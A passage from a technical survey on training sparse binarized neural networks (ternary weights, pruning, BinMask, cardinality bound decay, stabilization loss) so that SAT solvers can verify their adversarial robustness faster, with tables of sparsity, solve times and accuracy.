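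Jia and Rinard attribute this problem to the two kinds of layer sharing one T even though they behave differently during training. The 2020 networks had only fully connected layers, so they could not have this problem. The rule from *Trained Ternary Quantization* that fixes the share of zeros in each layer would prevent it by construction, but Jia and Rinard do not include that rule in their comparisons.

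### Pruning and retraining

A more established way to get a sparse network is to train a dense one, prune the weights with the smallest magnitudes, and retrain the rest. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) also reset the surviving weights to their random starting values before retraining. They hypothesized that a dense network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", whose starting values happen to let it learn as well as the whole network.

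On MNIST, a real-valued network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons was pruned by 20% of its remaining weights per round. It matched its original accuracy until only 3.6% of the weights were left. With new random starting values, the same sparse networks began to lose accuracy when about 21% of the weights were left. These sparsity levels are close to those of the ternary BNNs, so pruning is a serious alternative, at least for real-valued networks.

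Narodytska and colleagues noted that their ternary training resembles Frankle and Carbin's pruning method. The main difference, in their view, is that ternary training applies the threshold on every forward pass, while Frankle and Carbin train and prune in separate phases. Unlike a pruned weight, which is removed permanently, a ternary weight can therefore return from zero during the same run.

Pruning can also spread the zeros evenly, by removing the same share of weights from every layer. Frankle and Carbin did this for their fully connected network, but for deeper networks they ranked the weights of all convolutional layers together. In VGG-19, one of these deeper networks, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million. Pruning all layers at the same rate turned the smaller ones into bottlenecks. The even sparsity that would help a solver may therefore reduce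 accuracy in such networks.

Repeatedly pruning 20% of the remaining weights takes 14 rounds and 15 training runs to get down to 5% of the original weights. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes repeated pruning as the main way to find winning tickets, and adds that pruning alone is not reliable in large networks. The dense training also seems necessary. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) found evidence that winning tickets retrain to the same region of solutions as before, and concluded that pruning could not have found them without the dense training.

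Adversarial training multiplies this computation. Jia and Rinard trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and raised the number of PGD steps per image from 0 to 10 over the first 50. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so one run takes nearly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Fifteen runs would take about as much as 29,000 ordinary epochs. Jia and Rinard cited the computation needed for repeated adversarial training as a reason to look for another method.

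That reason is weaker against one-shot pruning, which removes all the unwanted weights at once and needs only two training runs. In Frankle and Carbin's MNIST experiments, one-shot pruning kept accuracy above the original network's until about 5% of the weights remained, although repeated pruning did better at the smallest sizes. Neither Narodytska and colleagues nor Jia and Rinard report verification times for a BNN pruned either way.

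## Spreading sparsity evenly across layers

Each nonzero weight in a convolutional layer adds a literal at every position where its filter is applied. Total sparsity, the share of zeros among all weights, therefore predicts the length of a convolutional network's formula poorly. The length depends more on which layers the zeros are in.

### Counting literals instead of weights

The small MNIST network of Jia and Rinard has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 100 and 10 neurons. The filters cover 4 × 4 pixels and move two pixels at a time, so the image shrinks from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 and then to 7 × 7. Each filter in the second layer takes all 16 channels of the first as input, so it has 256 weights.

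| Layer | Weights | Positions per weight | Literals without zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 16 filters | 256 | 196 | 50,176 |
| Convolution, 32 filters | 8,192 | 49 | 401,408 |
| Fully connected, 100 neurons | 156,800 | 1 | 156,800 |
| Output, 10 classes | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 166,248 | | 609,384 |

The convolutional layers have 5% of the weights and 74% of the literals. If all the zeros were in the 100-neuron layer, the network could be 90% sparse and still keep three quarters of its literals. (The count ignores the image borders, where filters hang over the edge and lose some inputs. It also treats each pixel as one literal, although the box around an image may leave a pixel with no Boolean variable, or with several.)

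Engineers who prune networks for speed face the same mismatch, because each use of a weight also requires a multiplication. In LeNet-5, an early digit-recognition network, the fully connected layers have more than 95% of the parameters, but the two convolutional layers account for over 85% of the arithmetic, according to *SPRUNN* (2026). *FALCON* (2024) measures the arithmetic for a convolutional weight as output height times output width, which is also the number of constraints the weight enters in a BNN. In its example, pruning made a network 20 times smaller in memory but reduced the arithmetic by a factor of only 8 to 10.

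### How BinMask works

Ternary training uses one latent number per weight to decide both the weight's sign and whether the connection exists. BinMask, the alternative that Jia and Rinard propose, gives each weight W a second latent number M, called its mask weight. The network then computes with

w = sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2.

The second factor is 1 when M is positive and 0 when M is negative. So M switches the connection on or off, and W only sets whether an active connection is +1 or −1.

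Training starts with every connection on, because Jia and Rinard draw the latent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 and take the absolute value for M, which makes every mask weight positive. A small penalty then favours zeros in the mask. It applies to the mask bit rather than to M, so each active connection gets the same constant push towards zero, however large its M is, and an inactive connection gets none. The penalty's strength is only 10⁻⁷, but Adam, the optimizer they use, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so even a weak push can move M steadily when the data don't push it either way.

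W and M also get separate gradients. Let g be the derivative of the error with respect to w. If the straight-through estimator treats both sign functions as the identity, the product rule gives

- g · (sign(M) + 1)/2 for W, and
- g · sign(W)/2 for M.

Suppose an active weight is +1 and the data favour a lower value, so g is positive. Both latent numbers then fall. If W reaches zero first, the weight changes directly from +1 to −1, and the gradient for M changes sign and starts to push M back up. If M reaches zero first, the connection switches off. W then gets no more signal from the data and stays about where it was, but M still gets a signal and can switch the connection back on.

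A connection that returns keeps its old sign. If the opposite sign would be more useful, the gradient pushes M further down and the connection stays off. BinMask is less flexible here than ternary weights, which can move from zero to either sign.

The formula doesn't force the layers to become equally sparse. It penalizes a weight that enters one constraint as much as a weight that enters 196. A reviewer of the paper by Jia and Rinard asked why the new formula should fix the problems of ternary weights. If the shared threshold is to blame, as Jia and Rinard suspect, BinMask should help because the size of a layer's latent weights no longer affects which connections survive. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the sparsity they measured afterwards.

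One could also penalize each weight directly for its reuse. *Spartan* (2022) does this to reduce arithmetic in ResNet-50, a large real-valued image network. It counts each fully connected weight once and each convolutional weight N² times, where the layer's output is N × N. When the pruning rule also reduced the value it gave to weights with higher counts, the convolutional layers became sparser and the fully connected layers denser. Total sparsity fell, although the amount of arithmetic stayed the same. *FALCON* found that limiting both arithmetic and the number of weights gave fairly uniform sparsity across layers and better accuracy. A limit on literals would work the same way for a BNN.

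### The 2023 version

Jia and Rinard (2023), in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, turned the method into a general tool for real-valued networks. L0 regularization means penalizing the number of non-zero weights, whatever their size. They made three changes to the masks:

- Every mask weight starts at 0.3 instead of at a random value.
- Training clips mask weights to the range from −1 to 1.
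- The masks stay frozen for the first 10% of the epochs.

With the 2020 settings, training could switch off connections early, before their weights had learned anything useful. A typical mask weight began at about 0.007, and the learning rate, which is roughly the largest step Adam takes, was 0.0001. The mask weight could therefore reach zero in about 70 steps, while one epoch on MNIST has 469. Freezing the masks at the start prevents this. Clipping stops mask weights from falling far below zero, which lets inactive connections return sooner, since a mask weight of −5 would take five times as long to get back to zero as one of −1.

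Sparse versions of two image networks, ResNet32 and VGG19, were trained on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With a penalty of zero or 10⁻⁷, up to 97% of the weights became zero without a statistically significant loss of accuracy over four runs. Training took longer than for the dense versions, by 3% for ResNet32 and 11% for VGG19. Pruning and retraining would have needed at least one more full training run.

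Jia and Rinard conclude that decoupling weights from masks is a key part of effective L0 regularization. One reason they give is that a connection that was switched off can return with its earlier value, apart from any weight decay. Earlier pruning research found that sparse networks improve when connections can grow back, and that resetting weights to earlier values helps.

The sparsity experiments mainly compared BinMask with ProbMask, which draws its masks at random from learned probabilities. ProbMask was more accurate in a few CIFAR100 settings, but BinMask did better at all the high sparsity levels. Both methods keep masks separate from weights, so this comparison does not test whether that separation helps. The closest test is the 2020 comparison with ternary weights, which is also the only one of the two that measured verification times.

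### Small networks with balanced layers

For that comparison, Jia and Rinard trained their small network without adversarial examples, once with ternary weights and once with BinMask. They adjusted the ternary penalty until total sparsity was about the same. On MNIST, the zeros ended up in very different places:

| Layer | Zeros, ternary | Zeros, BinMask | Literals, ternary | Literals, BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
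| Convolution, 16 filters | 16% | 91% | 42,000 | 4,500 |
| Convolution, 32 filters | 40% | 90% | 241,000 | 40,000 |
| Fully connected, 100 neurons | 84% | 83% | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| Output, 10 classes | 36% | 92% | 600 | 100 |
| Whole network | 81% | 84% | 309,000 | 71,000 |

The literal counts are approximate because they are calculated from the architecture and the rounded percentages. The two networks have almost the same total sparsity, but the ternary one has more than four times as many literals. Nearly all of the difference comes from the convolutional layers.

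MiniSatCS, their solver for cardinality constraints, then checked 40 test images per network, with a limit of one hour per image:

| | MNIST, ternary | MNIST, BinMask | CIFAR10, ternary | CIFAR10, BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 97.59% | 97.35% | 54.78% | 55.22% |
| Zero weights | 81% | 84% | 82% | 79% |
| Mean solve time | 756 s | 0.002 s | 0.267 s | 0.003 s |
| Median solve time | 4.281 s | 0.002 s | 0.006 s | 0.003 s |
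| Timeouts | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verifiable accuracy | 0% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

BinMask reduced the mean solving time on MNIST by a factor of nearly 400,000. However, six of the 40 ternary runs hit the time limit, and they contribute 540 seconds of the 756-second ternary mean. A limit of one day per image might have made the ratio larger, and a limit of one minute would have made it far smaller. The median solving time does not depend on the limit in this way, and it fell by a factor of about 2,000.

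The gain on CIFAR10 was much smaller, about 90 times by the mean and two times by the median. The typical image was already easy with ternary weights, and BinMask mainly removed a few slow cases. Neither CIFAR10 network was provably robust on any of the 40 images, so these times measure how long the solver took to find a misclassified image, not how long a proof would take.

Each figure comes from a single trained network, but an earlier version of the paper reports similar comparisons with other settings. On MNIST, the ternary network's mean was 212 seconds in one comparison and 965 seconds in another, while the BinMask network took at most 0.001 seconds. On CIFAR10, the ternary means were 64 and 381 seconds, compared with 0.27 seconds in the final version. BinMask was faster every time, but the size of its speedup on CIFAR10 evidently varies widely between runs and settings. Jia and Rinard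 have published their code, trained networks, and scripts to repeat the training and verification.

One of the earlier CIFAR10 comparisons shows that a network with fewer weights can have more literals. The ternary network had 86% zeros and the BinMask network 80%, which left about 30,000 weights in the ternary network and 44,000 in the BinMask network. But the ternary zeros were again concentrated in the 100-neuron layer. By the same count as for MNIST, the ternary network had about 483,000 literals and the BinMask network about 100,000. The BinMask network's mean solve time was 0.31 seconds, compared with 381 seconds for the ternary network, but it was less accurate, at 50.09% compared with 52.76%.

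### Why a fourfold reduction might matter so much

Cutting a formula's literals to a quarter does not necessarily make it thousands of times easier to solve. The reviewer who asked about the formula also asked whether sparsity helps because the solver has fewer variables or because propagation gets easier. With MiniSatCS, the number of variables is probably not the reason, because the solver adds no helper variables and both MNIST networks have 4,804 hidden neurons.

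Easier propagation is a more plausible explanation, because balance changes the fan-in of individual neurons far more than the network-wide average suggests. With 91% of weights at zero, the 16 filters of the first layer have about 23 non-zero weights in total, so the average filter takes input from 1.4 pixels, compared with 13 for the average ternary filter. In the second layer, the average fan-in falls from 154 to 26.

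A neuron that reads a single bit can only copy it, negate it or output a constant. The solver can therefore deduce the output from the input and, unless the output is constant, the input from the output. When a neuron reads 13 bits, the solver usually can't deduce anything until several inputs are fixed.

Low fan-in also means that more neurons have fixed outputs before the search begins. Many pixels keep the same rounded value everywhere in the box, especially in the black background of MNIST. Suppose that one pixel in five can change, scattered at random. A neuron that reads 13 pixels then has about a 5% chance that all its inputs are fixed, compared with 80% for a neuron that reads one pixel. In real images the pixels that can change are not scattered so randomly, but lower fan-in still makes it more likely that all of a neuron's inputs are fixed. Each neuron with a fixed output then gives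 the next layer one more fixed input.

There are also fewer connections between the layers. Without zero weights, each output bit of the first layer would appear in up to 128 constraints in the second, because four overlapping filter positions cover it and there are 32 filters. Ternary training leaves about 77 of these connections, and BinMask leaves about 13. A guess about one bit therefore affects fewer constraints, and the solver has fewer counters to update.

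Small savings of this kind can add up to a large speedup because each bit that the solver must guess can double the number of cases to search. Eleven fewer guesses could therefore reduce the number of cases by a factor of about 2,000. This could explain the measured speedup, but Jia and Rinard did not count guesses or propagations for the two networks, so the explanation is untested.

The networks also differ in robustness, which complicates the comparison. The solver proved robustness for 21 of the 40 images with the BinMask network and for none with the ternary one. If small changes to the image alter few bits inside a network, the network should be both more robust and faster to verify. Some of the speedup may therefore come from what the BinMask network learned rather than from where its zeros are.

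### Matched accuracy and matched sparsity

The two adversarially trained ternary MNIST networks allow a fairer comparison with BinMask because Jia and Rinard chose the weaker penalty to match BinMask's accuracy and the stronger one to match its sparsity.

| Training | Zero weights | Test accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Mean solve time | Median solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary, weaker penalty | 80% | 94.72% | 30% | 187 s | 0.105 s |
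| Ternary, stronger penalty | 93% | 89.53% | 35% | 0.005 s | 0.002 s |
| BinMask | 94% | 94.31% | 52% | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |

At nearly equal accuracy, the median solve time was about 100 times shorter with BinMask than with ternary networks. At nearly equal sparsity, BinMask only cut the median solve time by about half, but its accuracy was almost five percentage points higher. So ternary networks are also quick to verify when nearly all their weights are zero, and BinMask's advantage is mostly that it can reach this sparsity while losing less accuracy.

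The small CIFAR10 network fits this pattern. After adversarial training for ε = 8/255, the ternary version had 95% zero weights and the BinMask version had 96%, and both had a median time of 0.002 seconds. Test accuracy was 32.59% with ternary weights and 37.75% with BinMask.

BinMask also has higher verifiable accuracy in the MNIST table, at 21 of 40 images compared with 14 or 12 for the alternatives. Jia and Rinard take this as a sign that BinMask makes the network more robust by limiting its capacity. The evidence is thin, because the comparison uses only 40 images and one network per method.

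Without adversarial training, ternary networks were slightly more accurate than BinMask networks in three of the four settings that Jia and Rinard tried. The exception was the small CIFAR10 network. The largest gap was on the large CIFAR10 network, where ternary training reached 69.25% and BinMask reached 67.46%.

### Large networks

The large network has four convolutional layers with up to 64 filters and three fully connected layers, with nearly two million weights in total. When trained on MNIST without adversarial examples, it remained slow to verify with either method. The mean solve time was 2,522 seconds with ternary weights and 2,595 seconds with BinMask. About 70% of the runs timed out in both cases, so balanced sparsity was not enough to make this network practical to verify. With so many timeouts, we cannot tell from the means which version is harder to verify.

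BinMask spread the zeros more evenly across the layers. Both versions had 86% zeros in total, but the four convolutional layers had 9%, 21%, 21% and 28% zeros with ternary weights, compared with 84%, 61%, 65% and 61% with BinMask. By the same count as before, this reduces the number of literals from about 8.1 million to 4.1 million. The BinMask network still has 13 times as many literals as the small ternary network, which already caused timeouts. Jia and Rinard attribute the slow solving to high cardinality bounds, which averaged 115 per neuron in the ternary network and 119 in the BinMask network.

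On the large CIFAR10 network without adversarial training, BinMask lowered the share of timeouts from 20% to 5% and the mean time from 823 to 300 seconds, but the median rose from 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. The default penalty had left this network too dense, so Jia and Rinard made the penalty 25 times stronger. BinMask removes the need to tune a threshold, but the penalty can still need adjusting for a new network.

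## Cardinality bounds and how often neurons fire

In the large MNIST network, the average bound stayed above 100 with either kind of sparse training, and most solver runs timed out. Jia and Rinard therefore added a training penalty, called cardinality bound decay (CBD), that lowers the bounds directly. They argue that a low bound b should help because the formula gets shorter, the solver can infer a neuron's output sooner, and the output becomes more predictable.

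### What a low bound changes

The shorter formula helps only solvers that need counters, because the length of a counter grows with n × b. MiniSatCS uses no counters and adds no helper variables, so the speedups measured with it must have other causes.

If a neuron's output is true when at most b of its n literals are true, then b + 1 true literals settle it as false, and n − b false literals settle it as true. Jia and Rinard mention only the first inference, which comes sooner when b is low, when they give their reasons for lowering b. Yang and colleagues note in their description of MiniSatCS that the solver also makes the second inference. A low b delays this second inference.

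An example with 20 literals shows why there is still a gain. Suppose that each literal is true with probability ½, independently of the others, and that the solver learns their values one at a time:

| | At most 10 of 20 | At most 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Output is false after | 11 true literals | 6 true literals |
| Output is true after | 10 false literals | 15 false literals |
| Average number of literals needed | 17.3 | 11.9 |
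| Probability that the output is true | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| Entropy of the output | 0.98 bits | 0.15 bits |

The lower bound saves about five literals on average, because the answer that now comes sooner is also by far the more likely one.

A low bound also helps when the solver guesses the output first. If it sets "at most 5" to true, five true literals force the other 15 to be false. Only 21,700 of the 1,048,576 inputs fit this guess, compared with 616,666 for "at most 10", so a wrong guess should lead to a conflict quickly. Setting "at most 5" to false gives the solver almost no information, since 98% of the inputs fit.

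The last row of the table measures predictability. If an output is true with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a constant. For fair, independent literals, it is highest when b is about n/2 and falls as b moves away in either direction, which is the third reason for lowering b.

Real activations are not independent, though. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and neurons with the same inputs tend to have the same output. If all 20 literals always had the same value as each other, "at most 5" would be true half the time, just like "at most 10", so lowering the bound would not make the result more predictable.

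Not every literal is true half the time. If each of 20 independent literals is true with probability ¼, "at most 5" is true 62% of the time and "at most 10" is true 99.6% of the time, so the neuron with the lower bound is less predictable. It is easy to measure how often a single neuron fires, but much harder to measure the joint behaviour of a layer. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a dataset the size of MNIST gives reliable estimates of joint entropy only for layers of up to about ten neurons.

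### Accurate networks and balanced neurons

Much of the work on training accurate BNNs aims for unpredictable neurons, because a neuron carries a full bit of information about the input when it fires half the time and very little when it almost never fires.

Batch normalization already pushes neurons towards balanced outputs by centring each sum before the sign function. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) lists more balanced outputs among its benefits, and *PiC-BNN* (2026) calls it essential for high accuracy because it makes neurons use both output values.

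Qin, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Forward and Backward Information Retention for Accurate Binary Neural Networks*, made entropy an explicit goal. They subtract the mean from the latent weights before taking signs, so that about half of the binary weights are positive. If a neuron's weights add up to zero and its inputs all have the same average, its weighted sum is zero on average, so it should fire about half the time. They also rescale the weights. On CIFAR10, balancing and rescaling together raised the accuracy of a binarized 20-layer network from 83.8% to 84.9%. Without part of the rescaling, accuracy was 84.3%, so balancing accounts for at most part of the gain.

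*Equal Bits* (2021) forces exactly half the weights to be positive throughout training, which nearly maximizes the entropy of each channel's activations. *BiBERT* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a binarized language model.

In *Regularizing Activation Distribution for Training Binarized Deep Networks*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2019) penalize one-sided neurons directly. They call a channel degenerate if its output is nearly constant. Their penalty starts when the average value before the sign function is more than one standard deviation from zero. If the values are normally distributed, such a channel gives the same output more than 84% of the time. The "at most 5 of 20" neuron is about two standard deviations from balance, so this method would penalize it, even though its imbalance is supposed to help a solver.

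The full method raised the accuracy of a binarized AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 36.1% to 41.3%. But the method also includes two penalties against poor gradients, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from balance.

There is also evidence against balancing the two outputs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Accuracy of Binary Neural Networks using Unbalanced Activation Distribution*, moved the threshold of the sign function away from zero so that one output became rarer. This raised the accuracy of all five ImageNet networks they tried by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The largest gain was from 51.2% to 54.2%. Two small MNIST networks gained about 0.2 points.

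The best threshold shift for one CIFAR10 network was 1.2. If the normalized sums follow a standard normal distribution, a neuron with that threshold fires about 12% of the time and carries about half a bit of information. But when the network contained an extra activation function that already skewed the distribution, a further shift of the threshold lowered accuracy.

So accurate networks do not need perfectly balanced neurons, and the conflict with verification may be milder than the entropy argument implies. No published study appears to have tested how activation balance affects verification time. Jia and Rinard measured bounds and solve times but not how often the neurons fired.

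### The penalty

For each neuron, CBD adds the following term to the error that training minimizes:

L = η · max(b − τ, 0).

The strength η sets the trade-off between accuracy and solve time, and τ is the bound below which the penalty stops. Above τ, the downward push is constant, so a neuron with a bound of 150 gets the same push as one with a bound of 10. A negative τ would make no sense, because a neuron whose bound is below zero is already constant. Jia and Rinard use τ = 5 in all their reported experiments. One reviewer thought τ could greatly affect both speed and accuracy and asked whether they had tried other values.

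Gradient descent can act on b because b depends on the trained parameters. Before rounding, the bound of a neuron is

b = m + μ − βσ/γ,

where m is again the number of weights equal to −1, and μ, σ, β and γ are the batch normalization constants. Since μ is the mean of the neuron's sum, m + μ is simply the average number of true literals. Training can therefore lower b in two ways, by increasing the offset βσ/γ or by reducing that average.

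The offset alone does little to lower the bound of a neuron with many inputs. With 784 fair, independent literals, the number that are true has an average of 392 and a standard deviation σ of 14. Raising β/γ from 0 to 2 lowers the bound only to 364, but the neuron then fires about 98% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5 would take a β/γ of nearly 28, which would make the neuron effectively constant. Correlated inputs make σ larger and the offset more effective, but a wide neuron with a very low bound will usually need a lower average as well.

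The average falls when the neuron reads fewer inputs or when its literals are rarely true. Neither change has to make the neuron one-sided, so in principle a neuron can have a low bound and still be balanced. For example, a neuron that needs at least 5 of 10 independent literals, each true half the time, has a low bound and fires 62% of the time.

The penalty also affects the weights, since each weight of −1 adds one to m. With BinMask, training can reduce m by switching off a connection with weight −1 or changing its weight to +1.

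Without such a penalty, training may not move the bounds far from their starting values. Kim and colleagues found that β acts as an adjustable threshold, and that the final thresholds depended heavily on their starting values. With the usual starting value of β = 0, the bound starts at the average number of true literals.

CBD penalizes only high bounds, although very high ones are as easy for a solver as very low ones. Jia and Rinard argue by symmetry that pushing all bounds down does not rule out any useful function, because negating the literals turns a very high bound into a low one.

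The rule penalizes some easy neurons too heavily. For example, "at least 700 of 784" gets a penalty of 695η, while the equivalent constraint, "at most 84" of the negated literals, would get only 79η. To reach the form with the lower penalty, training would have to flip every weight and the sign of γ. This should rarely matter, because most bounds start near n/2 and the penalty pushes them away from high values.

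### Results with BinMask

Jia and Rinard tested CBD on the large convolutional network with adversarial training, for ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR10. They again checked 40 test images per network with a one-hour limit.

On MNIST, going from no penalty to the strongest one lowered the mean bound from 148.3 to 2.7 and the mean solve time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds. Natural accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. The true speedup is larger than the measured factor of nearly 500,000, by an unknown amount, because 65% of the runs without the penalty hit the time limit. Those runs account for 2,340 of the 2,443 seconds. The solver also proved robustness for 52% of the images with the penalty, compared with 5% without it.

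On CIFAR10, the mean solve time fell from 206 to 0.009 seconds, but natural accuracy fell from 53.91% to 35.17%. Even the weakest penalty lowered accuracy by 13 points. Two timeouts account for 180 of the 206 seconds, and the typical image was already quick to solve. In a comparison that used a penalized network with 38.75% accuracy, the median time fell only from 0.052 to 0.011 seconds, a speedup of about five times.

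PGD accuracy on CIFAR10 rose while natural accuracy fell. The network without the penalty was not provably robust on any of the 40 images, and the one with 38.75% accuracy was provably robust on eight. Some of the drop in natural accuracy may therefore come from the increase in robustness, which usually lowers natural accuracy, and not from the low bounds themselves. Without adversarial training, CBD lowered the same architecture's accuracy on CIFAR10 by only about four points, from 67.46% to 63.18%, and cut the mean solve time from 300 to 1.4 seconds. However, a reviewer of Jia and Rinard's paper saw no noticeable pattern in how PGD accuracy changed with η.

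An earlier version of the paper gives more detail on what happens between the extremes. These networks also had adversarial training, but with slightly different settings:

| Dataset | η | Mean bound | Largest bound | Zero weights | Natural accuracy | Mean solve time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 235.4 | 561.6 | 72% | 99.01% | 2,201 s | 60% |
| MNIST | 0.00001 | 8.1 | 61.9 | 83% | 98.73% | 1,332 s | 30% |
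| MNIST | 0.0005 | 3.4 | 11.6 | 88% | 97.05% | 0.318 s | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 334.7 | 771.4 | 68% | 53.51% | 3.343 s | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.00001 | 14.5 | 66.7 | 86% | 48.17% | 3.642 s | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.0001 | 5.0 | 33.9 | 81% | 42.35% | 0.048 s | 0% |

The mean bound alone is a poor guide to solve time. The weak penalty cut it by a factor of 23 on CIFAR10, but solving did not get faster on average. On MNIST the weak penalty cut it by a factor of 29, but 30% of the runs still timed out. The large speedups came only with the stronger penalty, which reduced the mean bound from 8.1 to 3.4 on MNIST and from 14.5 to 5.0 on CIFAR10.

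The two penalized CIFAR10 networks also help separate the effect of the bounds from that of sparsity. The network trained with the stronger penalty had more non-zero weights (19% instead of 14%), yet solving was about 75 times faster, so sparsity alone cannot explain the speedup. But its accuracy was also six points lower, so the networks differed in other ways too.

How training reached such low bounds is unclear. In the final MNIST experiments, the share of non-zero weights fell only from 18% to 13%, while the mean bound fell by a factor of 55. Unless the new zeros were concentrated in layers with few weights but many neurons, the neurons must have come to read literals that are rarely true, or to give nearly the same output for every image. Firing rates would show which of these happened. Each setting was trained only once, so small differences between these figures mean little.

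### Ternary weights and the largest bound

CBD also lowers the bounds of ternary networks, but it speeds up solving much less. Jia and Rinard compared the two kinds of sparse training on the large MNIST network without adversarial examples:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Mean bound | Largest bound | Mean solve time | Median solve time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 99.07% | 115.3 | – | 2,522 s | 3,600 s | 68% |
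| Ternary + CBD | 95.58% | 4.3 | 146.3 | 886 s | 21.7 s | 20% |
| Ternary + tenfold CBD | 92.91% | 3.2 | 157.7 | 342 s | 4.7 s | 5% |
| BinMask | 98.94% | 119.4 | – | 2,595 s | 3,600 s | 70% |
| BinMask + CBD | 96.88% | 3.8 | 22.3 | 0.664 s | 0.028 s | 0% |

With the ordinary penalty, the mean bounds are almost the same, 4.3 for ternary weights and 3.8 for BinMask, but the largest bounds are 146.3 and 22.3 respectively. Jia and Rinard attribute the difference in solve time to these largest bounds. A network with a low mean bound can still have a few neurons that need well over a hundred known inputs before the solver can infer anything about their output. If such a neuron is in a convolutional layer, the problem repeats at every position of its filter, 196 times in the second layer of this network.

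The largest bound does not fully explain the solve times. Making the penalty ten times stronger raised the largest bound slightly, to 157.7, but the mean solve time fell from 886 to 342 seconds. The number of neurons with high bounds may matter as much as the highest bound, but the paper gives only the mean and the maximum. The networks also differ in robustness, and a more robust network may be easier to verify for reasons unrelated to the bounds. The solver proved 70% of the images robust for BinMask with CBD and none for ternary weights with the ordinary penalty.

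CBD also made the ternary networks denser. To keep the share of zero weights comparable, Jia and Rinard had to make the separate weight penalty five times stronger, which may have contributed to the loss of accuracy. With the tenfold CBD penalty, the share of zero weights still fell from 87% to 78%.

Adversarial training reduced the ternary network's largest bound to 73.1, and the mean solve time dropped to 0.034 seconds with no timeouts. But this network classified only 81.33% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 96.26% for the adversarially trained BinMask network, which was also faster to verify.

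## Fixing neurons and removing ineffective layers

Sparse weights and low bounds help a solver partly because it can determine more output bits before it has to guess. In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues also trained networks directly to increase the number of these bits. A neuron is stable if its output bit is the same for every image in the box around a test image. A constant can then replace the neuron's constraint in the formula.

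### Pushing bounds through a block

Finding stable neurons requires computing a range for each value in the network, starting with the pixels. Narodytska and colleagues' networks first shift and rescale each pixel, then take its sign. If a pixel's lowest and highest allowed values give the same sign, its bit is fixed. Otherwise, it is free.

Each neuron in the next layer then has a lowest and a highest possible sum:

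lb(s) = Σ lb(x) over weights of +1, minus Σ ub(x) over weights of −1

ub(s) = Σ ub(x) over weights of +1, minus Σ lb(x) over weights of −1

Both bounds go through batch normalization, and they swap places if the scale is negative. If the results have the same sign, the neuron is stable. If not, its output could be −1 or +1, and the next layer uses that range.

The paper's appendix works through the neuron with weights [−1, −1, 1], which fires when

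z = 0.1(−x₀ − x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 0.2 ≥ 0.

Suppose x₀ and x₁ are −1 for every image in the box and x₂ is free. The sum −x₀ − x₁ + x₂ is then between 1 and 3, so z is between 0.4 and 0.6. Both bounds are positive, so the output is fixed at 1.

This neuron is constant even without the two fixed inputs. Their effect is clearer in the other neuron of the running example, which has weights [1, −1, 1]. Its z is between −0.3 and 0.3 when all inputs are free, but at least 0.1 when x₀ is +1 and x₁ is −1. These two values already make the required two literals true, so this neuron becomes constant too.

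A fixed bit also simplifies the constraints of the next layer. A literal that is always true lowers both n and b by one, and a literal that is always false lowers only n. For example, if a neuron needs at least 5 of 20 literals to be true, and 4 are always true and 6 always false, the remaining constraint is "at least 1 of 10", and its counter has 10 entries instead of 100. If one more literal were always true, this neuron would be stable too.

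A SAT solver can deduce the same fixed bits by propagation before its first guess, so computing them in advance mainly shortens the formula. A faster search requires a network with more stable neurons.

The ranges can also be too wide, because they ignore relationships between neurons. If one neuron copies x and another outputs ¬x, exactly one of them is true, but the ranges also allow both or neither. This error can grow with depth. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) reports that simple interval bounds on a real-valued MNIST network overcounted unstable neurons by less than 2% in the first two layers, but gave 70 instead of 32 in the third.

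### The stabilization loss

Xiao and colleagues worked with ReLU neurons, which output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They added a term to the training error that favours bounds with the same sign:

L = −tanh(1 + ub·lb).

The term is −0.85 for bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, −0.72 for −0.3 and 0.3, and almost +1 for −3 and 3. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a neuron with bounds of −3 and 3 gets hardly any push towards stability, while one with bounds of −1 and 1 gets a strong push.

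Narodytska and colleagues borrowed this term but had to change how training computes the bounds. In a BNN, the bounds must become bits again after every block, and the sign function has no useful derivative. They therefore apply hard tanh, which clips values to between −1 and 1, before taking the sign. This mimics how training handles ordinary activations.

The other change is to batch normalization, which computes its mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images. The bounds pass through the normalization but do not contribute to these statistics, because they are not activations from real images.

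Stability is a stronger property in a BNN than in a ReLU network, because a stable BNN neuron has a constant output, while a ReLU neuron that is always active still passes on changes in z.

### Smaller formulas, but not always more robust networks

Narodytska and colleagues initialized the stabilized networks with the weights of their trained ternary networks, which gave better accuracy. The table shows the effect of adding the stabilization loss, with formula sizes for ε = 5 grey levels.

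| Dataset | Sparse training | Test accuracy | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ternary | 96.4% → 95.9% | 63,000 → 42,000 | 224,000 → 146,000 |
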